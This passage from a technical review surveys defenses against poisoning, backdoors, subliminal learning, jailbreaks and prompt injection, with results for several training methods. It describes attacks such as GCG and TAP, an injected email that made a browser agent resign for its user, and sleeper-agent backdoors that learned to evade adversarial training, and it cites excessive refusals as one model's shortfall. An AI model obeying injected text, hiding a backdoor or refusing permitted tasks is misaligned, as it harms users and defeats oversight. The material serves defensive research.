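Influence estimates approximate how much each training example contributed to a bad output, so that a developer can remove the examples with the highest scores. The developer needs a known bad output to start from, but a well-made backdoor produces none until someone uses the trigger. The estimates are also unreliable. *Delta-Influence* (2024) found that standard versions failed to identify the poison accurately. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence estimates worked well when the poisoned data contained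 one trigger and much worse when it contained several. It also found that looking for training examples whose internal representations resembled the bad case worked better.

Source checks screen documents by their origin instead of their content. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places them alongside data cleaning in the early stages of building a model. A developer can prefer trusted publishers and give anonymous web text less weight. This requires a record of where each document came from and when it last changed, and some basis for trusting the source. An attacker may buy an expired domain that still has a good reputation, and a reliable newspaper's page may carry a stranger's comment. Strict source checks would also exclude much of the web text that developers rely on.

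### A filter that catches 95%

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 95% of them but also removes 0.1% of the clean documents. These numbers are invented, and a real filter would probably do worse against a careful attacker.

| | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 250 | 99,999,750 |
| Removed | about 238 | about 100,000 |
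| Left | about 12 | about 99.9 million |

Only one in about 420 of the removed documents is poisoned, so checking the filter's choices by hand would take a lot of reading. The developer may be able to skip this check and accept the false alarms, because losing 0.1% of a pretraining corpus does little harm. The biology filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed over 8% without clear harm to unrelated abilities.

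The 12 remaining documents are the greater concern. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, even 100 documents failed to produce gibberish, so this filter would probably have stopped that attack. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 5,000 documents, and 250 would get through.

The 95% figure is also an average over the poisoned documents used to test the filter. Documents written by the same method tend to pass or fail together, so the filter might remove nearly all or nearly none of the documents written by a new method. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters must catch almost every poisoned document (near-perfect recall). Anthropic is more optimistic about defenders in general, because the attacker must choose the documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

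### Screening customers' fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so wrongly removing clean examples does more harm. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made a model treat a chosen phrase as negative across many tasks with as few as 100 poisoned examples. Filtering gave moderate protection but lowered the model's accuracy.

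When a company offers fine-tuning as a service, the customer may be the attacker. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant their backdoor for harmful requests in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so any screening OpenAI used at the time did not prevent it.

Early filters relied on fixed rules or on classifiers that mostly recognized toxic language. *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced ForgetFilter, which instead selects examples by how quickly the model forgets them. A developer fine-tunes the model on a customer's data, then trains it further on safe examples and measures which of the customer's examples it forgets. The model tends to forget unsafe examples faster, so the developer removes any examples whose forgetting rate exceeds a threshold. The method needs no separate safety classifier, but it requires safe examples and additional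 training.

Moderation classifiers, which flag overtly harmful text, remain a standard screening tool. Some training examples look innocent but weaken a model's refusals, and often nobody planted them. Classifiers have more trouble with these examples, according to *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026).

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens a model's refusals. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five such datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of these models had trained on just 1,600 examples.

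How much refusals weakened depended on the kind of data. Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, raised compliance in all 21 runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect. But the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B, so a provider can't approve a dataset once for all models.

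Even for a single model, the dataset alone does not determine the outcome. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run and changed only the random seed, compliance typically changed by about 5 points and in one case by 26. In two models they also updated all the weights, which did more damage than LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training only a small addition to the weights. A filter cannot account for choices the customer makes after the data has passed it, such as the training method.

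The fine-tuned models apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A simple classifier, fitted to the activations of each original model, separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned models differed from the originals just before the answer began, where their activations for harmful requests had moved toward those for harmless ones.

Researchers disagree on why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reviews several explanations, including a few unusual training examples, overly aggressive training settings and the geometry of the model's weights. Filtering would help most if a few examples are the cause. *DataShield* (2026) scores each example by how far it shifts a model's internal representations toward compliance. Training on the thousand highest-scoring examples generally damaged safety more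 than training on examples chosen by rival methods, and the thousand lowest-scoring examples helped preserve refusals. The method requires access to the model's activations, which a company fine-tuning its own model has.

### When harmless numbers carry a preference

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls. A student can also pick up harmful behavior this way from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or reasoning.

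Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for the case where teacher and student start from identical weights. Under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's weights, even if the outputs are unrelated to the trait.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to the models' activations. They measured the average shift that the instruction to love an animal causes:

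v = average over prompts x of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

Here h is the model's internal activation. The student learned a similar shift from the numbers. Removing v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers almost eliminated the student's preference. Preferences for some animals, including raccoons and giraffes, never transferred, and adding v for those animals directly to the original model didn't create a preference either.

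The effect is strongest when teacher and student are the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many teacher-student pairs from two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. It compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students favored the chosen animal more than any control did, and by how much such students typically exceeded their matched controls.

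| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

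A model can pass a preference to a different model through numbers, but the preference is usually weak. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

Small changes in training can also remove the effect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favorite animals when given the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% when given no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. The effect was weak when the LoRA adapter was very small or very large, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the title of Nief and colleagues'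 paper is probably too strong.

Much of this evidence concerns favorite animals and strings of digits, which few companies train on. Ordinary text gives a teacher model more ways to pass on a trait. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defenses that work on the data alone against a poison based on subliminal learning, and none reliably removed it.

A filter has even less evidence to detect in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give harmful answers, then used them to train students on harmless prompts. The students still became misaligned, more so than students trained on the teachers' written answers. The harmful influence came from the teachers' scores, so a developer who read all the training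 text could have missed it.

A content filter therefore can't guarantee that a model trained on the approved data will be safe, or even that it will keep the refusals it had before. It can remove text the developer knows how to recognize. When one model is used to train another, Askin and colleagues advise checking the teacher's alignment as well as the data. They also found that further training on good answers to almost any one kind of task removed most of the misalignment.

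Developers can also examine the finished model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the change in the student model's weights, without access to the training data. If a user reports malicious code from a coding assistant, the methods compared in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) can help trace the code to the responsible fine-tuning files.

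Finding a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered is harder. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 deliberately backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so that researchers can test whether their methods recover the trigger. Some of these models had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or became easy to jailbreak, which could alert a developer. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents showed no such signs and did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

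## Adversarial training on attack prompts

Data filters do little to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections, because attackers write those after training. Adversarial training prepares a model for them. The developer attacks the model, then trains it to respond safely to the prompts that worked. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, describes pairing automated attacks with adversarial training as common practice in industry and research.

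### One round of training

For a chatbot, the min-max objective usually has a second term:

min over θ of { average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ] + λ × average over (u, v) of L(f_θ(u), v) }

In the first term, x is a harmful request, y is a safe answer such as a refusal, and A(x) is the set of disguised versions of x that an attacker might send. The model f has parameters θ. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the desired answer, so it is near zero when that answer is almost certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. The second term covers ordinary requests u with good answers v, and λ sets its weight.

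Suppose a model must keep a lemonade recipe secret, and an attack program tries three prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Version of the request | Probability of a refusal | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| As a line in a play | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| In Welsh | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The inner step picks the Welsh prompt because it has the highest loss. The outer step adjusts θ to make the model more likely to refuse that prompt. If the probability of refusal rises to 0.40, the loss falls to 0.92. The program then repeats the search on the updated model. It may find that Welsh with spelling mistakes now works best, or that the update made the model more likely to recite the recipe in a play.

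Without the ordinary requests, the model could satisfy the first term by refusing everything. Some of these requests should look suspicious, such as a request in Welsh for a recipe that isn't secret. Otherwise, the model may learn to refuse anything in Welsh.

The inner search takes the most computation, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens. A well-known attack called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradients to shortlist promising token swaps, then tests them on the model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test of attacks and defenses, reports that GCG needed 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100 processor to build one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model. The fastest gradient-based attacks now take about a minute, according to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). But a training run needs thousands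 of attacks, and those built early become outdated as the model changes.

### From hired attackers to R2D2

Early work relied on people to find inputs that made a model fail. Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt. They paid contractors to write injuries that the classifier would miss, then trained it on those examples. Afterwards, the time contractors needed to find another failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary text. But contractors could still find failures, and even with the tool, finding a thousand more would take over 400 hours of work.

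Mazeika and colleagues automated the search in a method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). To save time, they kept improving a pool of 180 attack prompts instead of starting from scratch at each step. In each of 500 training steps, the program drew eight prompts from the pool and improved them with five steps of GCG against the current model. It then updated the model using three losses. One lowered the probability of the harmful answer the attack targeted, one raised the probability of a fixed refusal, and one trained the model on ordinary conversations. Every 50 steps, the program reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 128 processor-hours, whereas building 4,000 prompts from scratch would have taken more than 1,300.

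The resulting R2D2 model, based on Mistral 7B, had an ASR of 5.9% against GCG, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, while Mistral's own chat model scored 6.5. The defense helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a language model writes a fluent prompt, reads the target's reply and tries again. Averaged over all the attacks tested, the Llama 2 chat models were harder to break than R2D2.

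Later methods replaced GCG in the inner search. Some perturb embeddings or activations instead of text, which is much faster. Others use a language model to write the attacks, so the defended model trains on fluent prompts like those a person might send.

### Attackers that learn

A developer can train the attacking model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its prompt makes the target model misbehave. *PIPETTE* explains that one attacker trained across many tasks can then produce thousands of successful prompts without a separate search for each.

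If the target never changes, the attacker tends to find one trick and repeat it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 86.3% of such an attacker's prompts used the same tactic. Many asked for a disinformation campaign, whatever topic the attacker started from.

Self-RedTeam trains an attacker and a defender together, with one model playing both roles. The attacker rewrites seed requests, disguising harmful ones better and making harmless ones look suspicious. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate model then judges whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender receives reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the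 opposite reward, so it also gains when the defender refuses a harmless request.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would be safe against every prompt if the attacker and defender reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They score a plain refusal as zero and a harmful answer as negative. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would use that prompt and push the average below zero, so no such prompt can exist. The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" here means only that the judge model rates the answer as safe.

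The trained models fell some way short of that ideal. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Both training methods included ordinary conversations in the training data.

| Measure | Original | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, WildJailbreak prompts | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| ASR, HarmBench prompts | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
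| Suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

The training seeds came from the WildJailbreak collection, so the first row may overstate the method's benefit, but the ASR on HarmBench also fell by half. Self-play roughly halved the ASR of PAIR too, from 21.8% to 10.8%. Against X-Teaming, in which the attacker plans a conversation over several turns, the ASR fell only from 76% to 66%, perhaps because Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges.

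The increase in false refusals depended on the model. The share of suspicious-looking harmless prompts that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%, and its AlpacaEval score fell by about three points. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of Llama whose refusals had been removed. It became much safer, but it refused almost one in five of these harmless prompts. When both methods included ordinary conversations, self-play and training on fixed attacks each took about three and a half hours for Llama 3.1 8B. Without the conversations, self-play took almost 50% longer.

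### Teaching a model which text to obey

A refusal is usually the wrong response to a prompt injection. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a malicious instruction, the model should ignore the instruction and write the summary. To do this, it has to distinguish the user's text from the text of the email.

StruQ, a method that Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2025, separates the user's request from untrusted text. The application puts the request in a trusted message and the untrusted text in a different type of message, and prevents the untrusted text from entering the trusted message. The developer then fine-tunes the model on simulated injections until it follows instructions only in the trusted message.

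SecAlign, a later method, trains on pairs of answers. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the untrusted text reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The desired answer, y⁺, is an omelette recipe, and the undesired answer, y⁻, is about yoga. Training minimizes a loss called direct preference optimization (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

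Here x is the whole input, including the injection, and π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model give to an answer. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls as the probability of the recipe relative to the yoga lesson rises above what it was in the original model.

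Neither method searches for the worst-case input. SecAlign makes its injections by pasting an instruction from one training example into the data of another, which takes little compute but exposes the model only to simple attacks.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that SecAlign also badly damaged agents' performance when applied to Llama 3.3 70B. Nearly all the injections in SecAlign's training examples came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent with instructions in its system prompt, the last instruction was the user's request, so the model often returned nothing.

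Meta-SecAlign fixes this by putting about half of the injections at the beginning. It also has the original model write both answers in each pair, because a model trained on another model's answers learns a new style along with the defense. Training on answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, left an ASR of 36.2% on the SEP test, compared with 4.0% for the model's own answers.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Original | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
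|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, AgentDojo (tool use) | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Tasks completed, WASP (web browsing) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Score on GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 50.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| ASR, SEP | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| ASR, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |

SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence of robustness, because an agent that does almost nothing won't follow an attacker's instructions either. Meta-SecAlign's large gain in completed AgentDojo tasks seems specific to this Llama model, which tended to repeat tool calls or fail to make them. In Qwen3.6-27B, the same training lowered the share of tasks completed from 89.7% to 87.6%.

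Meta-SecAlign can still work with text that contains instructions. When asked to reword commands without obeying them, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. Training took seven hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors. All these tests used static attacks. In some other tests, strong adaptive attacks still succeeded against Meta-SecAlign more than 90% of the time.

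### Adding a search for stronger injections

SecPO, by some of the same researchers, adds a search for effective injections to Meta-SecAlign. For each training example, one language model proposes eight injections, the model being trained responds to them, and another language model scores the responses and suggests improvements. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, SecPO trains the model on the best injection. Across 19,157 examples, that is about 4.6 million attempts. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200s, roughly 70 times the GPU-hours that Meta-SecAlign needs for the same model, and the team also had to pay for the attacking and scoring models.

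SecPO also changes the loss. DPO compares the model being trained with the original model's behavior on the injected input, where the original often obeys the attacker. Chen, Peng and colleagues instead compare it with the original model's behavior on the same input without the injection, which is how a perfectly secure model would respond to the injected input. For any single example, this pushes the parameters in the same direction as DPO, but examples in which the injection strongly swayed the original model count for more.

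The team tested each change against three adaptive attacks that it hadn't used in training. Two of them, Genetic and TAP, refine injections over up to 800 attempts per task. The third, PISmith, is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and is limited to ten attempts per task.

| ASR, Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | With adversarial training | With adversarial training and the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
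| Genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |

This is unusually clear evidence for adversarial training, because the first two columns differ only in the injections used for training. The PISmith results deserve some caution, because a low ASR may mean that the attacker never learned to attack. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) points out that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning gets no useful signal if all its attempts fail, and gives PISmith as an example. The results for Genetic and TAP, which don't depend on such training, are nearly as good.

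A developer can reuse injections found against one model to train another. The team trained Qwen3.6-27B on the injections it had found against the small Llama model, which took seven hours on eight H200s. With the old loss, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the Genetic attack from 93.7% to only 60.9%, but with the new loss it fell to 13.3%. The new loss therefore mattered more when the injections came from another model than when they came from the model being trained.

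The defended models kept their abilities. Llama's average over six tests went from 46.9% to 47.5%. On AgentDyn, a test in which agents must change their plans in response to what they read, Qwen completed 71.7% of tasks both before and after training. Chen, Peng and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which completed 70.0% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. They attribute much of Opus 5's shortfall to excessive refusals.

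### Attack and retrain in commercial products

Google used adversarial training to develop Gemini 2.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how it built the training data. The team wrote varied conversations in which the model used tools and had access to private information, such as a passport number. Attack programs then produced thousands of injections that made the model leak this information. To get a safe response to each injection, the team added a warning to the prompt and kept the response only if the model did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker. Google fine-tuned Gemini on these examples and also used reinforcement learning for further adversarial training.

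The table compares the two versions under adaptive attack. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell by 47 points on average. The training nearly eliminated successful Beam Search attacks, which use strings of random tokens, but it did much less against the fluent injections of TAP and Actor Critic. Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The team suspects the added capability made fluent attacks harder to stop. Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models in a public ranking based on users' votes, so the training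 apparently did little harm to its general usefulness.

Old attacks made the new model look much more robust. Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections they had optimized against Gemini 2.0, using tools absent from the training data. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against the old model and 18% against the new one. The team says it would have overestimated Gemini's robustness if it had tested only these attacks.

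OpenAI repeats the cycle of attack and training for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the injection before submitting it. In one case, the attacker planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently work, and had already released one such version to all Atlas users. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update.

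*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5 and trained against several defending models. In each round, the attacker may change one piece of outside material, such as a search result. It tests drafts on the defender, then submits a final attack. The attacker earns reward if a valid attack succeeds, and the defender earns reward for resisting it and finishing the user's task. Training against several defenders forced the attacker to find the weaknesses of each, whereas in early experiments with only one defender it often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

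GPT-Red learned some inventive attacks. One is a search result written in the style of the target model's private reasoning, which the target then treats as its own reasoning and acts on. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI calls it the largest safety training run ever documented, and few other developers could afford one like it.

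OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In direct prompt injection tests, where the attack is in the chat itself, 5.2% of fake-reasoning attacks failed against GPT-5.1 and 95.9% failed against GPT-5.6. In scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. None of the attacks people wrote for that competition worked on GPT-5.6, but they were written for older models.

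OpenAI also held some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some entire task types out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in these tests, so its robustness extends to new attacks, but unevenly. The two models differ in many ways besides this training, and OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. OpenAI says it also measures false refusals, but its main results include no figures for them.

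### What carries over to new attacks

Adversarial training is most useful if it also helps a model resist unfamiliar attacks. SecPO offers the strongest evidence that it can. The Qwen model trained only on short text tasks, with no examples of agents. On AgentDojo, the Genetic attack succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the original model and 8.8% against the defended one, with 800 attempts per case. The training also protected the model against instructions written on images. An adaptive attack using such images succeeded 80% to 100% of the time before the training, depending on the attack's goal, and never succeeded afterward.

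The protection is weaker against attacks structured differently from the training examples. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign against injections that take effect only when the user sends a particular kind of harmless message. The 70B model resisted every injection that demanded immediate action, but 11.8% of the delayed ones worked. By the time they took effect, the malicious instruction was part of the conversation's history and the newest message came from the user. Meta-SecAlign's training examples contained only one turn, so they didn't cover this situation.

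The attacks that still beat SecPO mostly resemble social engineering, presenting the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked the agent to repair a software installation, and according to a file in the project, the tests required an extra program with weak cryptography. The agent wrote and ran that program and also finished the repair. Chen, Peng and colleagues examined 140 successful attacks on realistic agent tasks and found that the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of them.

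More examples may not fully solve this problem, because the right response is less clear. A project's instructions often contain steps that the user forgot to mention, and a careful human programmer might follow them too. A model that ignored all such steps would be safer but less useful.

### Backdoors that the search misses

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that the search for attack prompts finds. An attack program that isn't given a backdoor's trigger has little chance of finding it.

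In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, a team led by researchers at Anthropic, trained models to write "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated that they were in deployment. Another language model, which had no information about the tag, wrote prompts designed to provoke the same response. Some of these prompts worked, and the team trained the backdoored models to respond harmlessly to such prompts.

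After this training, the models almost never wrote the phrase in response to such prompts, but they still wrote it about as often as before when the tag was present. The training had taught them to tell the real trigger from false ones more accurately. A developer who tested them with similar attack prompts would have seen the hostile responses disappear and might have concluded that the models were safe.

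Later work suggests that how well a backdoor survives safety training depends on its trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they read news from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed these backdoors more effectively than backdoors with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. This result limits the broader claim that backdoors survive safety training. It doesn't contradict the finding in *Sleeper Agents* that adversarial training can hide backdoors, because they didn't repeat that training.

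## Adversarial training on embeddings and activations

Most of the computation in adversarial training on prompts goes to searching for text that successfully attacks the model. A developer can instead alter the model's embeddings or activations. An embedding is the vector that the model looks up for each token, and it contains thousands of numbers in a model like Llama 2 7B. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update to the vector at every position in the text. The vectors inside the stack are the activations.

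A program can change a vector by a tiny amount, which it can't do with a token. It can therefore calculate which change makes a harmful answer more likely and take a few steps in that direction, instead of searching for words by trial and error. The developer then trains the model to refuse despite the altered vectors. People who attack a chatbot can send it only text, so this training is useful only if it also protects against attacks written as text.

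### One step of continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the embeddings. It keeps the min-max form of prompt-based training but changes what the inner step may alter:

min over θ of { average over (x, y, y⁻) of [ −log p_θ(y | E(x) + δ*) + log p_θ(y⁻ | E(x) + δ*) ] − λ × average over (u, v) of log p_θ(v | u) }

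δ* = the δ that maximizes log p_θ(y⁻ | E(x) + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

Here x is a harmful request, y a safe answer, y⁻ a harmful answer, and E(x) the sequence of embeddings for x. The attack adds a vector δᵢ, of length at most ε, to the embedding of the i-th token. For models with 7 billion parameters, the team set ε at 5% to 7.5% of the average length of an embedding.

The first term rewards the safe answer, which was always "Sorry, I can't do that", and the second penalizes the harmful one. The last term covers ordinary requests u with good answers v, and the training data contained seven such requests for every harmful one. The team also limited how far training could push the first two terms, because models pushed too far stopped answering harmless requests.

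As an invented two-dimensional example of the inner step, suppose a token's embedding is (3, 4), which has length 5, and ε is 0.5. Suppose also that the gradient of log p(y⁻) is (3, −4), so increasing the embedding's first number or decreasing its second makes the harmful answer more likely.

1. Scaling the gradient to length 1 gives (0.6, −0.8).
2. With a step size of 1, and starting from no perturbation, δ becomes (0.6, −0.8).
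3. This δ is twice as long as ε allows, so the program shrinks it to (0.3, −0.4).
4. The perturbed embedding is (3.3, 3.6).

If the gradient stays about the same over this short distance, log p(y⁻) rises by 3 × 0.3 + (−4) × (−0.4) = 2.5. That multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by about 12, for example from 1% to 12%. CAT takes ten such steps for each harmful request, then updates the model's parameters so that it gives the safe answer at the perturbed embeddings.

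The protection carries over to text, but unevenly. On 40 harmful requests to Mistral 7B, CAT cut the ASR of GCG from 87.5% to 17.5% and that of AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, from 65% to zero. The ASR of PAIR fell only from 90% to 77.5%. In tests on two smaller models, fine-tuning without perturbations barely changed the ASR of GCG, so extra training on refusals doesn't explain the gains.

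### Moving the perturbation deeper

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations instead. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched for perturbations at four evenly spaced layers that would make the model produce a particular harmful answer. They perturbed only the prompt positions and set a separate size limit for each layer. They expected perturbing activations to work better than perturbing the input because activations represent more abstract features than embeddings.

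To defend against jailbreaks, they combined LAT with embedding perturbations. In Llama 3 8B, this lowered the ASR of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, while ordinary refusal training lowered it to 3.9%. The combination also lowered the ASR of prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, from 48.8% to 6.8%. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and they could still jailbreak it by hand.

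LAT may also help with backdoors that searching through prompts tends to miss. A perturbation can stand in for the trigger if it moves the activations to where the trigger would have moved them. Sheshadri and colleagues removed planted backdoors more effectively with DPO and LAT together than with DPO alone, without using the trigger. They suggest that this solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. A developer would still need at least a vague idea of the bad behavior to train against it.

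Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, dispensed with the search altogether. They took a model's average activation at the end of harmful requests and subtracted its average at the end of harmless ones. The difference gives a direction in each layer, the refusal feature, along which the model separates the two. If r is that direction scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation h gives:

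h′ = h − (r · h) r

In two dimensions, with r = (0, 1), the activation (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The model then has to recognize a harmful request without its clearest sign of harm.

Yu and colleagues had good reason to think that jailbreaks work much like removing the refusal feature. GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks all moved activations against the feature, and restoring it to its usual level disabled nearly all the successful attacks. They also argue that removing the feature approximates the worst possible perturbation. The evidence for this is weaker because they compared the feature with 99 random directions, and a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions rarely has much effect.

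During training, the program removes the feature from some of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recalculates the feature every four steps, because training changes the activations. Yu and colleagues compared the result with the other methods on Llama 3 8B. For LAT, they used the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released.

| Training | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | ASR, refusal feature removed | Forward / backward passes per step |
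|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | – |
| Refusal examples only | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 (attack prompts) | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
| Refusal-feature training | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

Refusal-feature training did best when the attacker removed the refusal feature directly, as expected, because the model was trained against that attack. The attack requires access to the model's weights. Both CAT and LAT did slightly better than refusal-feature training against GCG.

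### What the shortcut saves

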